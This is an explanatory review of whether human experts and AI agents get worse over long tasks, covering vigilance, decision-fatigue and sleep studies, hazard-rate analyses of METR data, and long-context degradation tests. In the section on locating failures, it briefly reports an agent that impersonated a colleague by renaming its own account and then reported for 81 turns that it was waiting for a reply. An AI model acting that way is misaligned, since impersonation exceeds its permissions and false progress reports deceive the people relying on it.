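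The specialists' individual decisions provide better evidence. In *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (2024), Taylor-Phillips and colleagues found no significant change in the share of cancers that specialists detected as a batch went on. The specialists also became faster and raised fewer false alarms. In laboratory studies, by contrast, people usually raise fewer false alarms over time but also miss more signals.

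Rarity cannot explain the difference from Mackworth's results, because the rates were similar. About one woman in 114 had a detected cancer, and about one clock movement in 150 was a signal. The way people work probably matters more. A specialist can look at an image for as long as necessary and pause between cases, whereas a double jump of the pointer lasts only an instant. Every mammogram also requires a decision, and having to make decisions prevented slowing in Adams's experiments. Long training and seeing many similar images in a row may also help.

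The result also applies only to decline within a batch. Specialists who have already read several batches may start the next one tired, so they could still get worse over a whole day.

### Decision fatigue

*Assessing Decision Fatigue in General Practitioners’ Prescribing Decisions* (Maier, Powell and colleagues, 2024) describes decision fatigue as "a gradual shift toward decisions that are less cognitively effortful" after long periods of deciding. The best-known evidence is *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011), a study of more than 1,000 Israeli parole rulings. Judges granted about 65 percent of requests at the start of a session, almost none by the end, and about 65 percent again after a food break. The researchers suggested that tired judges made the easier choice of leaving a prisoner where he was.

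Attributing the pattern in parole rulings to fatigue requires that the order of cases be unrelated to their merits. Weinshall-Margel and Shapard (2011) objected that prisoners without lawyers, who are less likely to get parole, tended to come last before a break. Danziger and colleagues replied that the pattern remained when they accounted for legal representation. Glöckner (2016), in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*, argued that because favourable rulings take longer, they will drop before a break if judges avoid starting long cases then, even if the judges are not tired. His simulations suggested that the true effect was much smaller than the published one.

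Other field studies have similar weaknesses. *Decision fatigue among military primary care physicians* cites findings that doctors prescribe more antibiotics as a shift advances and more opioids for back pain late in the day. But patients who come late may differ from those who come early. *An integrative review on unveiling the causes and effects of decision fatigue* includes a study of 605,835 earnings forecasts, in which analysts became less accurate and relied more on rules of thumb when they issued many forecasts in a day. But analysts may leave the companies they care least about until last.

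*No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare* (Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues, 2025) avoided much of this problem by studying nurses on a Swedish medical advice line. Calls go to whichever nurse is free, so nurses on different shifts get similar patients at any given time. The researchers specified their tests before they had the data. They predicted that tired nurses would more often choose their own most common urgency rating for that type of call, and would rate calls as more urgent to be safe.

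Nurses gave the highest urgency rating to 14.8 percent of calls at about 8 a.m. and 21.1 percent at about midnight. This fits the second prediction, but more urgent problems may also arrive at night, when ordinary clinics are closed. The researchers therefore compared nurses finishing a morning shift with nurses starting an afternoon shift during the same half-hours. The first group had worked for 6.5 hours on average and the second for 0.6. The odds of choosing the usual rating were only 7 percent higher among the nurses finishing a shift, a difference that could easily be chance, and their urgency ratings were 0.07 points higher on a five-level scale. Differences between calls before and after breaks were also small, and in the opposite direction.

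Andersson and colleagues calculated that the data were at least 22 times more likely if fatigue had no effect than if it had the predicted one. This overstates the evidence, because they treated effects of up to ten points as plausible on a scale that spans only four. If they had assumed effects of about a tenth of a point, the shift comparison would instead have favoured an effect on urgency by roughly three to one, though an effect that small would hardly matter in practice. The study is strong evidence against a large effect in this kind of work, but each of the main tests used fewer than 10,000 calls rather than the whole dataset. The study also measured only which ratings nurses chose, not whether those ratings were right.

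### Which errors increase

The evidence is strongest for late and missed responses after sleep loss. Cohen and colleagues found that people's slow responses became much slower while their fastest ones changed relatively little, which suggests that attention fails intermittently. People also make more false starts after a night without sleep, though this increase is smaller. This suggests that they aren't simply becoming more reluctant to respond, as people keeping watch often become.

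In the Boston trial, interns on the traditional schedule made 21 percent more serious medication errors and 5.6 times as many serious diagnostic errors, though the second figure is based on only about 24 errors versus 3. The evidence that tired people fall back on defaults is even weaker, because it comes mostly from studies that could not rule out differences between early and late cases.

Practice can also hide the effects of fatigue. In the 14-day experiment that Van Dongen and Dinges describe, people did repeated addition and subtraction as well as the PVT. Those who spent eight hours a night in bed improved steadily at arithmetic, while those who spent four hours hardly improved at all. Someone who looked only at the four-hour group might have concluded that they could manage on so little sleep, because their arithmetic did not get worse.

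## How to tell whether an agent gets worse within a run

Scores can stay steady during a decline, as they did for the short sleepers who hardly improved at arithmetic. With AI agents, it is easier to see a decline where there is none. Agents fail long tasks more often than short ones, but they would even if they worked as well at step 400 as at step 1, because a long task has more steps that can go wrong.

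### Long tasks fail more often anyway

Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability *p*, whatever happened before, and a single wrong step ruins the task. It then completes a task of *n* steps with probability

*P*(success) = *p*ⁿ.

If *p* is 0.99, the agent completes 90 percent of 10-step tasks, about half of 69-step tasks, 37 percent of 100-step tasks and less than 2 percent of 400-step tasks. This agent has no time-on-task effect, because its per-step error rate stays at 1 percent instead of rising during the run.

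An agent's success rate at a single task length doesn't show whether its error rate rises during a run. If one agent's error rate climbs steadily from 1 to 2 percent over 100 steps and another's stays at 1.5 percent, both complete 22 percent of 100-step tasks. On 50-step tasks, the first completes 53 percent and the second 47 percent. Comparing success rates across many task lengths can therefore reveal a rising error rate, but only if long tasks differ from short ones in nothing except length. Most of the debate about agents has relied on such comparisons.

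Researchers usually describe these curves in terms of the hazard, the chance of failing at a given step for a run that has not yet failed. The hazard equals the per-step error rate only if every error is fatal. Agents that repair some of their errors have a lower hazard, and it can rise if they make repairs less often, even if they don't make more errors.

### Constant or falling hazard

Much of the evidence comes from METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents mainly on software tasks. METR measures a task's length by how long a skilled person needs to do it. An agent's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time.

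Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that each agent has a constant hazard, meaning that its chance of failing, if it hasn't failed already, is the same for each minute the task would take a human. Its success rate then declines exponentially with task length, and its half-life is its time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50 percent chance of completing a one-hour task has a 25 percent chance of completing a two-hour task.

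If the hazard is constant, the task length for 80 percent success is about 0.32 times the length for 50 percent. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50 percent time horizon of 59 minutes, so it should have reached 80 percent on 19-minute tasks. METR estimated 15 minutes, which Ord considered close enough given the noisy data. He took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks are chains of subtasks that must all succeed, and that agents were poor at recovering from earlier mistakes.

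People did better on long tasks than a constant hazard would predict. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, and more than 20 percent of the time on 12-hour tasks. Ord puts the constant-hazard prediction for 12 hours at 6.25 percent, but by his squaring rule it should be about 0.4 percent. He thought people might be better at correcting failed subtasks, but warned that combining people of different ability could produce the same pattern.

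Ord changed his mind about agents in February 2026. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, credits Gus Hamilton, who had fitted a more flexible curve, the Weibull, to METR's data the month before:

*S*(*t*) = exp[−(*t*/*s*)^κ],

where *S*(*t*) is the chance of succeeding on a task of length *t*, *s* sets the overall scale, and κ determines how the hazard changes. The hazard is constant if κ is 1, rises if κ is greater than 1 and falls if κ is less than 1. Hamilton's estimates of κ were below 1 for every model, with many near 0.6, and about 0.37 for people. Ord found it convincing that the result was statistically significant for every model, and concluded that the hazard falls as a task goes on.

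This makes a large practical difference. If two agents both have a one-hour time horizon, one with a constant hazard and the other with a κ of 0.6, the first succeeds on 6 percent of four-hour tasks and the second on 20 percent. But the first is 99 percent reliable on tasks of up to 52 seconds, and the second only up to 3 seconds. Ord cautions that these extremes are very uncertain. METR's own curve, the log-logistic, fits the data slightly better than the Weibull and gives a 99 percent horizon 20 times as long.

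### How mixed tasks imitate a falling hazard

Ord's conclusion goes beyond the data, because these curves compare tasks that take a person ten minutes with different tasks that take four hours, and do not follow any single task as it goes on. Ord had noted in a 2025 footnote that if some tasks are easier per minute than others, combining them will make the hazard appear to fall even if it is constant in every task.

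Suppose half of the tasks have a hazard of 1 percent per step and half have a hazard of 10 percent. At the first step the pooled hazard is 5.5 percent. After 20 steps, 82 percent of the runs on easy tasks have survived, but only 12 percent of the runs on hard tasks. Easy tasks now make up 87 percent of the surviving runs, so the pooled hazard is

(0.82 × 1% + 0.12 × 10%) / (0.82 + 0.12) ≈ 2.2%.

The pooled hazard has fallen by more than half, although no agent has become more reliable. Even if every agent got worse, with its hazard rising by half over those 20 steps to 1.5 or 15 percent, the pooled hazard would still fall from 5.5 to about 2.6 percent.

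There is good evidence that METR's tasks are mixed in this way. METR ran each agent on the same task several times. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, calculated that if the time a task takes a person fully determined an agent's chance of success, the agent's runs on a task would all succeed or all fail in about 60 percent of cases. The actual figure was 83 percent. An agent may therefore nearly always succeed on one task that takes a person an hour and nearly always fail on another.

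### Two runs of the same task

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, worked out exactly what the curve across tasks can and cannot establish. METR's log-logistic curve is

*S*(*t*) = 1 / [1 + (*t*/*h*)^β],

where *h* is the time horizon and β sets how steeply success falls. Zhao assumes that the hazard has the same shape in every task but that each task multiplies it by its own difficulty. Let *k* be the shape within a task, with the same meaning as κ: above 1 for a rising hazard, below 1 for a falling one. Zhao proved that any *k* equal to or greater than β can produce exactly the same curve. If β is 0.8, the hazard within each task could be falling, constant or rising, and no amount of data from single runs would distinguish these cases. The same is true of the Weibull curve, so Hamilton's κ of 0.6 means only that *k* is at least 0.6.

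Repeated runs can show whether the hazard changes within a run. If the hazard is constant, two successful half-hour runs are exactly as likely as one successful hour-long run at the same difficulty, because both require the agent to go 60 minutes without failing. If the hazard rises, the agent is more likely to fail in the second half of the hour than in a fresh half-hour, so two short successes are more likely than one long one. If the hazard falls, two short successes are less likely than one long one.

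In symbols, a task with difficulty *Z* has a success probability of exp[−*Z*(*t*/*s*)^*k*]. Two independent runs both succeed with the square of that probability, which doubles the exponent. Lengthening the task by a factor of 2^(1/*k*) has the same effect. Averaging over tasks of every difficulty gives

*P*(both runs succeed at length *t*) = *S*(2^(1/*k*) × *t*).

An experimenter can therefore find *k* by measuring the distance between the curves for one success and for two. With a time horizon of one hour and a β of 0.8, a single run on a half-hour task succeeds 64 percent of the time whatever *k* is. The chance that two runs both succeed is 47 percent if *k* is 0.8, 50 percent if it is 1 and 57 percent if it is 2.

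Zhao applied this to two public releases of METR's data, which have 170 and 228 tasks and share 155. No model's 95 percent interval for 1/*k* lay entirely above 1, which would have been clear evidence of a falling hazard. For many of the strongest models, the interval lay entirely below 1, which suggests a rising hazard. GPT-5's estimate in the older release was 0.30, with an interval from 0.12 to 0.54. At that estimate, GPT-5 was as likely to succeed twice on a one-hour task as to succeed once on a 74-minute task. With a constant hazard, the single task would have been two hours long.

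Runs launched together may share a fault, such as a slow server. Their outcomes would then match more often than those of independent runs, and the hazard would falsely appear to rise. Zhao therefore repeated the comparison using only runs from different batches, separated by gaps of at least an hour between start times. The table shows how many of the models with time horizons of at least 100 minutes had an interval entirely below 1.

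| Data used | Older release | Newer release |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks and all pairs of runs | 5 of 5 | 9 of 10 |
| Only pairs of runs from different batches | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Only tasks whose length METR measured by timing people | 3 of 5 | 0 of 10 |
| Only tasks whose length is an estimate | Too few tasks | 0 of 6 |

The last two rows show a serious weakness. Smaller samples give wider intervals, which could explain part of the change. But in the newer release, the typical estimate of 1/*k* across all eligible models also moved closer to 1, from 0.66 with all tasks to 0.78 with timed tasks and 0.98 with estimated ones. Combining the two kinds of task may have produced some of the apparent rise.

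The method also relies on the log-logistic curve, which Nguyen and Fithian give reasons to doubt. They found that tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI, while difficulty rises steadily with length outside that range. A curve that included this plateau predicted success on new tasks better than the log-logistic did on all 12 of their measures. Zhao's results mostly held when the analysis left out tasks under 8 minutes, but when Zhao fitted a curve with no fixed shape, every interval included 1.

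Even a reliable *k* above 1 would not prove that agents get worse as they work, because a four-hour task may contain harder problems than a one-hour task, not just more work. Failure would then become more likely with length even if an agent were equally good at every stage. Zhao acknowledges this and calls for experiments that observe the same task at several lengths.

Zhao shows that the curve across tasks cannot establish that hazards fall within a task, so Ord had no good reason to replace a constant hazard with a falling one. Zhao also finds some evidence from repeated runs that hazards rise, but this result is much weaker and does not settle the question.

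### Longer versions of the same exercise

A long task is less likely to mix different kinds of problem if it repeats one small operation many times. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (Hou, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested five models from 2025, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on tasks of this kind without tools such as calculators or code. The models replaced each letter in a string with the next one in the alphabet, added long numbers, or multiplied strings of Pauli operators, which are small matrices used in quantum mechanics. The researchers varied the length *N* and counted an answer as correct only if every position was right.

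If errors at different positions were independent, accuracy would fall exponentially with length. The data ruled this out on all 19 combinations of model and task. Accuracy stayed high for short strings and then dropped much faster than an exponential curve would. The researchers described this with the formula

*P*(all correct) = exp(−β₀*N*α^(*N*−1)),

where β₀ is a basic error rate (unrelated to Zhao's β) and α measures how fast errors accumulate with length. If α is 1, the formula reduces to independent errors. The fitted values ranged from 1.003 to 1.10, and even a small excess over 1 matters for long strings. With a β₀ of 0.001 and an α of 1.02, accuracy is 88 percent at 50 positions, 49 percent at 100 and practically zero at 200. With independent errors it would still be 82 percent at 200.

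The drop is better established than the formula. Three other formulas fitted about as well, and one of them, the stretched exponential, was the best of the four on 14 of the 19 curves. The stretched exponential is the same as the Weibull curve, but its shape parameter here is above 1, which means the hazard rises, whereas in Hamilton's fits it was below 1. Mixing easy and hard problems cannot explain a rising hazard, because a mixture of constant hazards always makes the pooled hazard fall.

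Hou and colleagues also found that Gemini 2.5 Pro could handle longer Pauli problems when they split each problem into parts and prompted it separately for each one. The length at which it got half the answers right rose from about 80 positions to 136 with two parts and 155 with three. If errors were independent, splitting would make no difference, because getting both halves right would be as hard as getting the whole problem right.

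These results are among the clearest signs that length itself makes models less accurate, but they do not show that a model gets worse *within* an answer, because *N* is the total length and not the position of an error. A model given 200 letters may make more mistakes from the first letter, because it has a longer string to keep track of, and then continue at the same rate to the end. To find a decline within the answer, a researcher would have to compare accuracy at the 20th and 180th letters in strings of the same length. The models also wrote ten answers in each reply, so longer problems meant a much longer reply. They wrote each reply in one go, without using tools or reading results, so the experiment is only a rough guide to how agents behave now.

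### Following errors from step to step

A more direct approach is to judge each step of real runs. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) covers 2,518 runs in software engineering, computer use and science. Every step of the software engineering and computer use runs was labeled correct or incorrect. After a correct step, the next step was wrong 3.0 percent of the time in software engineering and 5.3 percent in computer use. After a wrong step, it was wrong 40.4 and 58.1 percent of the time.

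Errors that come in clusters can cause a brief decline in performance without any gradual loss of ability. Suppose a computer-use agent has a 5.3 percent chance of error on its first step, and its chance of error on each later step depends only on whether the previous step was right. Its overall error rate will climb towards 11 percent because some steps now follow mistakes, but nearly all of that rise happens in the first five steps, and then the rate levels off. If the error rate kept rising for hundreds of steps, something other than clustering would have to be contributing.

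The clusters may arise without one error causing another. In the earlier example of mixed tasks, a run that has just gone wrong is more likely to be on a hard task, and so is more likely to go wrong again. This requires errors that don't end the run, and in the simple model most do. Rahman and colleagues also asked AI judges to sort mistakes into new ones and consequences of earlier ones. New mistakes fell from 58 percent of the total in the first third of a run to 39 percent in the last third. Their share would fall by this much if their number stayed the same while the total rose by half, so the drop doesn't show that agents made fewer new mistakes.

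Step-by-step labels also show how often agents succeed after a mistake. After their first mistake, agents still solved 72 percent of software engineering tasks, where failed tests often alerted them to the problem, but only 19 percent of computer use tasks. The same error rate can therefore lead to very different hazards.

The moment when a run visibly fails is a poor guide to when it went wrong. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was. Instead of finding Turner in the company chat, the agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner" and sent the question to someone else. It then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. Those turns followed from a mistake made before the waiting began, but someone who looked only at them might think the agent had got worse during the run.

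Wang and colleagues used an AI model to trace 95 failed runs by multi-agent systems back to their origins. The typical fault entered 18 percent of the way through the run, and its visible result typically appeared after another 67 percent of the run. This is good evidence that late failures often begin early, but weaker evidence that agents are more likely to err early, because the study recorded the earliest fault that contributed to each failure. At a constant error rate, the earliest of three or four such faults in a run would typically come 16 to 21 percent of the way through.

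### Other reasons for late errors

Late steps may be harder than early ones. A coding agent often begins by reading files and ends by tracking down a bug that several attempts have failed to fix. Some mistakes are also almost impossible early on. Rahman and colleagues found that the last part of a run contained many errors in checking the work or declaring it finished, which an agent can make only once it has some work to check.

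Errors can also make a run longer. Wang and colleagues point out that repeated failures can turn a task of 20 operations into one of 80. Long runs will then contain more errors than short ones, even if the agents' error rates did not rise as they worked. A fairer comparison would use the number of steps the task requires rather than the number the agent took.

Runs that reach a late step are also unrepresentative of all the runs that started. If agents stop when they fail, the runs still going at step 200 will mostly be on easier tasks, which can hide a real decline. If agents stop when they succeed, the remaining runs will mostly be on harder tasks or already in trouble, which can look like a decline even if no agent got worse. In most collections of real runs, agents stop for both reasons, so it is often impossible to tell which way the average is biased.

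Finally, the fault may be in the tools or the service. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) describes a bug that made the company's coding agent look as if it were tiring. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the context. Anthropic meant to clear the old reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour, to save money and time. But the software cleared it at every turn for the rest of the session and kept only the latest piece. The agent had less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices, and users complained that it was forgetful and repetitive.

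The bug, which affected only sessions that had been idle for an hour, lasted from 26 March to 10 April, and Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause. Two other changes made the complaints harder to interpret. Anthropic had lowered the default amount of reasoning in early March, and in mid-April it added an instruction to write less, which also made the agent's code worse. The model's weights were the same in old and new sessions, but someone who compared the two in those weeks could easily have concluded that the model wore out with use.

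Service faults can also end a run. Wang and colleagues searched a public collection of failed runs and found that in 26 of the 58 runs by one system, a content filter had shut down the agent in charge. The harness then produced a final answer that no agent had written. If each request has the same small chance of triggering a filter, longer runs will fail this way more often through the compounding described earlier, regardless of how well the agent works.

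### Giving the same test early and late

The best way to rule out most of these explanations is to give an agent the same test at different points in a run. Vigilance researchers do this routinely, since a double jump of Mackworth's pointer is as easy to see in the second hour as in the first. The English breast-screening trial did something similar by having one of the two specialists read some batches in reverse order. A researcher could ask an agent to check 200 unrelated files for flaws and reverse the order for half of the runs. If the agent misses more flaws in whichever files come last, the files themselves cannot be the reason.

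Zhao suggests scoring repeated runs of the same task at several stopping points when the task's steps depend on one another. Researchers can also insert an error deliberately to test whether it makes later errors more likely. If they judge every step separately, as Mittal and Sinha and colleagues have done, they don't have to infer a change in the error rate from the share of whole tasks completed.

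An engineer can also save everything an agent has to work with at step 10 and again at step 200, then give the same short test to many copies started from each saved state. A consistent difference in their scores must come from what changed in the saved state between those steps.

Detecting a small difference requires many tests. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in the error rate from 1 to 2 percent, a researcher needs about 2,300 independent answers from each point in the run. These answers should come from many runs on many tasks, because a single run, even if copied thousands of times, may have had unusually good or bad luck by step 200. Even then, a difference would not show what caused it, because by step 200 the context is longer and also contains more of the agent's mistakes. To find out which matters, a researcher has to vary one without the other.

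## The effect of a longer context

Researchers can test whether length alone makes a model worse by adding irrelevant text to the context. The question and the facts needed to answer it stay the same, and there are no earlier mistakes to mislead the model. Researchers have run many such tests, though mostly on single questions rather than long runs.

### Why length might matter

Language models draw on earlier text through a mechanism called attention. Each time a model produces a token, it gives every token in the context a score, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and uses the weights to average the tokens' information. Because the total is fixed, every extra token takes some weight from the others.

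Suppose one token matters and *n* others are equally irrelevant. If the relevant token's score is higher than theirs by Δ, its weight is

e^Δ / (e^Δ + *n*).

With a Δ of 8, the relevant token gets 75 percent of the weight among 1,000 competing tokens but only 3 percent among 100,000. The fact is still in the context and its score is the same, but the other tokens now make up almost all of the average.

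This example is only an illustration. Real models repeat the calculation in many parallel units, called attention heads, and again in dozens of layers, so a few heads that pick out the right token may be enough. Training on long texts can also increase the differences between scores. In the example, Δ only has to rise from 8 to 12.6 to bring the relevant token back to 75 percent among 100,000 competitors.

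Dilution looks a little like the shift of attention described by the resource-control theory of human vigilance, except that a model's attention shifts because of what is in the context, not how long the model has been running.

Misleading text can do harm out of proportion to its length. In the same example, a misleading token that scores 7 above the ordinary ones gets as much weight as about 1,100 of them. Four such tokens would cut the relevant token's weight among 1,000 competitors from 75 to 36 percent.

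A model may also use a fact badly because it is far back in the context, even when no other text competes for its attention. Attention depends partly on the distance between two tokens, and few training texts put a question 100,000 tokens after the fact that answers it. In 2023, Nelson Liu and colleagues found that models of the time made good use of facts placed at the beginning or end of a long context but poor use of facts in the middle, a pattern they called "lost in the middle".

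### When the model can find every fact

In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) tested whether a longer context makes models perform worse even when they can find everything they need. They split short problems into evidence and a question, put the evidence at the start and the question at the end, and filled the gap with essays by the programmer Paul Graham. The problems included school maths, multiple-choice questions, short programs, and adding three numbers from a list of 50. In a separate test, the models had to copy out the evidence and the question, and any difference from the original counted as a failure.

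With 30,000 tokens of input, the small open model Llama 3.1 8B copied the text perfectly for 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems, but its accuracy in answering them was about 24 points lower than when the input contained no essays. When it added three numbers, its accuracy fell from 96 to 37 percent by 7,000 tokens, while its copying score fell by only 8 points.

The researchers tested copying and problem-solving separately, so perfect copying doesn't prove that the model used the evidence when it solved the problem. In one example, a problem gave *x*₁ as 100 and *x*₂ as equal to *x*₁, and asked for *x*₂ + 46. With 25,000 spaces before the question, the model worked out that *x*₂ was 100 and then, in the next line of its reasoning, answered that it did not have the value of *x*₂.

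The researchers then replaced the essays with blank spaces, which contain almost nothing to distract a model. Llama and a second small model, Mistral 7B, did better than with essays but still lost at least 7 points on every task at 30,000 spaces. When the spaces came before the evidence, Llama still lost up to 20 points and Mistral up to 17. Distance does not explain this loss well, because the evidence was right next to the question, but competition from the spaces could.

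In another version, the researchers kept the gap but masked the filler, so the models could attend only to the evidence and the question. This ruled out dilution. With 30,000 masked tokens, Llama's score on adding numbers still fell from 97 to 47 percent, and Mistral's fell from 66 to 32. Distance is the most likely cause. Together, the tests suggest that dilution and distance both do some harm in these small models.

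However, the masked test may exaggerate the effect of distance. Llama's score on writing programs fell 50 points with masked filler but only about 19 with spaces, even though the spaces created the same distance and also competed for the model's attention. Masking leaves a long empty gap, which is unlike ordinary training text and may itself lower performance.

Larger models did much better. With 30,000 spaces between the evidence and the question, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 still added the three numbers correctly every time. GPT-4o lost 7 points on school maths and no more than about 3 on the other tasks, and Gemini gained 6 points on maths. But Claude lost 68 points on multiple-choice questions, which is so far out of line with the other results that something besides poorer reasoning may be responsible. Claude's published figures are also identical for two tasks, probably because of a copying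 error.

### Irrelevant text and near misses

Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) covers a wider range of models, 18 in all, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5. Chroma, a company that works on search for AI applications, put one sentence into a collection of essays or scientific papers and asked a question that only this sentence answered. On short inputs, the better models found the answer even when the question and the sentence had little wording in common. As the researchers added more filler, accuracy fell, and it fell faster when the wording was less similar. The sentence and the question had not changed, so the added text must have caused the decline. Accuracy did not differ notably across the 11 positions tested for the sentence, which suggests that "lost in the middle" poorly describes these newer models on simple searches.

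The researchers tested the effect of near misses, which are sentences that resemble the answer but don't answer the question. One question asked for the best writing advice the narrator had received from a college classmate, and the right answer was to write every week. The near misses described advice from a college professor, or advice from a classmate that the narrator no longer agreed with. Adding one near miss reduced accuracy, and adding four reduced it further. The effect was larger in longer contexts.

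When they failed, GPT models often gave a confident answer taken from one of the near misses, while Claude models more often said they could not tell. This resembles the difference between a false alarm and a miss, and a score that counts only right answers would not distinguish the two.

In Chroma's tests, all 18 models did better, on average, when the researchers shuffled the filler sentences. Simple dilution predicts no difference, because the shuffled and original versions contain the same number of tokens. Chroma does not offer a definite explanation.

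In a more realistic test, models answered 306 questions about past conversations. They read either the full history, about 113,000 tokens, or only the relevant parts, about 300 tokens. Every model did better with the short version. But the full version also required models to find the right passages, and it sometimes contained passages that looked relevant but weren't, so the gap reflects both the added length and a harder task.

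Chroma also asked models to copy a row of up to 10,000 repeated words with one odd word in it, such as "apples" in a row of "apple". At a given length, models were more likely to put the odd word in the right place if it came early. Their error rate may have risen within a single answer, which Hou and colleagues' experiments could not show, or they may have miscounted at a constant rate. Even at a constant rate, a model would be further off by the 9,000th word than by the 100th.

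### Unrelated work in an agent's history

Most of these tests ask for one answer, but *Evaluating Long-Context Reasoning in LLM-Based WebAgents* (Chung, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studied agents that browse live websites. The researchers took 56 tasks that an agent had already completed and split each into two requests, the second of which depended on the first. For example, the agent might have to find hotels near an airport, then restaurants near "that airport". Between the two requests, the researchers inserted records of unrelated tasks until the context reached a set length, from 25,000 to 150,000 tokens.

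Without the unrelated records, the agents completed 40 to 50 percent of the tasks. At 150,000 tokens, GPT-4.1's success rate fell from 44.4 to 2.7 percent, while that of o4-mini, a model trained to reason before answering, fell from 46.2 to 21.2 percent. The study's summary gives a success rate of less than 10 percent in long contexts, but o4-mini stayed above that.

*Beyond the Leaderboard* attributes these failures mainly to agents losing track of the goal and getting stuck in loops, not to retrieval failures. Chung and colleagues' figures do not support that distinction. Depending on the model, the agent never returned to the right website in 40 to 72 percent of attempts, all of which the researchers counted as retrieval failures. In many of these attempts, the agent continued with the last unrelated task. For example, an agent that should have been looking for a map of a Mexican theme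 park might keep searching for restaurants on Yelp because that was the latest activity in its history.

The experiment also changed where the agent started. When the researchers added the unrelated records, they moved the agent to the website where the last unrelated task had ended. Without the records, the agent had no irrelevant site to leave, so part of the drop may come from the worse starting point rather than the longer context. A cleaner test would add the same records and then return the agent to the right site.

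Most of an ordinary coding agent's context concerns one task, so it contains less unrelated text but probably more text that could be mistaken for what the agent needs, such as old versions of the file it is editing.

Ma and Liu (2025), in *Quantifying Laziness, Decoding Suboptimality, and Context Degradation in Large Language Models*, report a more encouraging result. They gave GPT-4o and DeepSeek models 12 facts at the start of a conversation, followed by up to 200 turns, each with 400 to 800 words of distracting text. The models retained the facts much better than the researchers expected. However, at each turn the models had to summarise the session or answer a question that depended on the facts. A model that repeats the facts in its summaries always has a recent copy, so the result is only weak evidence that models can recall something from 100,000 tokens earlier.

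### How far the effect has shrunk

The strongest models of late 2026 have nearly eliminated the effect of length on tests of finding the right passage. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives results for a test in which a long conversation contains eight similar requests and the model must retrieve the response to a particular one. Between 256,000 and 512,000 tokens, GPT-6 Astra scored 100 percent and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 91.5 percent. Between 512,000 and a million tokens, GPT-6 Astra scored 96.3 percent and GPT-5.6 Sol 73.8 percent, so the newer model lost about one-seventh as many points. The developer Simon Willison suggested that OpenAI may have overcome one of the field's continuing challenges.

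An agent has to reason about the information in a long context, as well as retrieve it from among near misses. The *PredicateLongBench* benchmark tests this reasoning with inputs of 128,000 tokens or more. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) reports that several leading models, including versions of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Opus 4.6, did well on the basic tasks, but every model's performance collapsed on harder versions. These models are older than GPT-6 Astra. The collapse also shows how length affects reasoning only if the same models can solve equally hard problems in a short context.

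The same difficulty affects GraphWalks, in which a model reads a list of links between points and must follow them. According to the website Agentpedia, when the task was to search outward from a starting point, Anthropic's Mythos 5 scored 91.1 with 256,000 tokens and 79.4 with a million, while the older Opus 4.8 fell from 85.9 to 68.1. But a longer input means a larger network to search, so the problem also gets harder, as Chroma points out. On the simpler task of finding which points link to a given one, Mythos 5 scored 97.5 even with a million tokens. The model can therefore read a million tokens, though length may still hurt its performance on the harder search.

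More context can also help. In *Letting Models Manage Their Own Context*, Devoto, Vem and colleagues (2026) had agents answer 90 questions about American government finances by searching a large collection of documents. The harness compacted the context whenever it reached 80 percent of a set limit. Raising the limit from 32,000 to 64,000 tokens increased the score of one current model, Kimi K3, from 41 to 52 percent. Over that range, the benefit of keeping more evidence evidently outweighed any harm from the longer text.

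### Steps or length

Mittal (2026) concludes that agents get worse because of the number of steps they take, not the length of their context. The evidence comes from 10,664 runs by nine models. Six were open models with 1.2 billion to 671 billion parameters, and the other three were GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku.

The study used four kinds of task. In Ledger, the model tracked several account balances through a series of operations. In Refchain, it followed the value of one variable among distracting statements. In Cipher, it applied a series of edits to a short piece of text. In ToolQA, the agent used a tool to follow a hidden chain, where inspecting each link revealed the next. A program checked every answer exactly, without an AI judge.

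For the first three tasks, Mittal compared three ways of giving the model the same operations, with 2 to 32 operations per task. The slope in the table shows how much the logarithm of the odds of success changes each time the number of operations doubles. The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure.

| Condition | What the model received | Slope | Odds after each doubling |
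|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | One operation per turn, with the full history | −0.44 | 64% of what they were |
| Compressed | One operation per turn, with a carried-forward state and only recent history | −0.69 | 50% of what they were |
| Padded | All the operations in a single turn | −0.40 | 67% of what they were |

At these slopes, a model that succeeded on 90 percent of two-step tasks would succeed on 61 percent of 32-step tasks in the natural condition and 36 percent in the compressed one. These two slopes differ by far too much for chance to explain. The padded slope was statistically indistinguishable from the natural one, although success in the padded condition was lower from the start.

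Mittal reasoned that context length was not the cause, because shortening the context sped up the decline instead of slowing it. The number of turns was not the cause either, because performance in the padded condition declined at about the same rate without any back-and-forth. The remaining explanation was the number of dependent operations.

The argument about the compressed condition is weak, because that condition removed useful information as well as shortening the context. Mittal acknowledges that the models lost the record of their earlier reasoning. A person keeping accounts from a running total and the last few entries would also do worse than someone with the whole ledger, but that would not show that long ledgers are harmless. Losing information may have hurt performance more than the shorter context helped.

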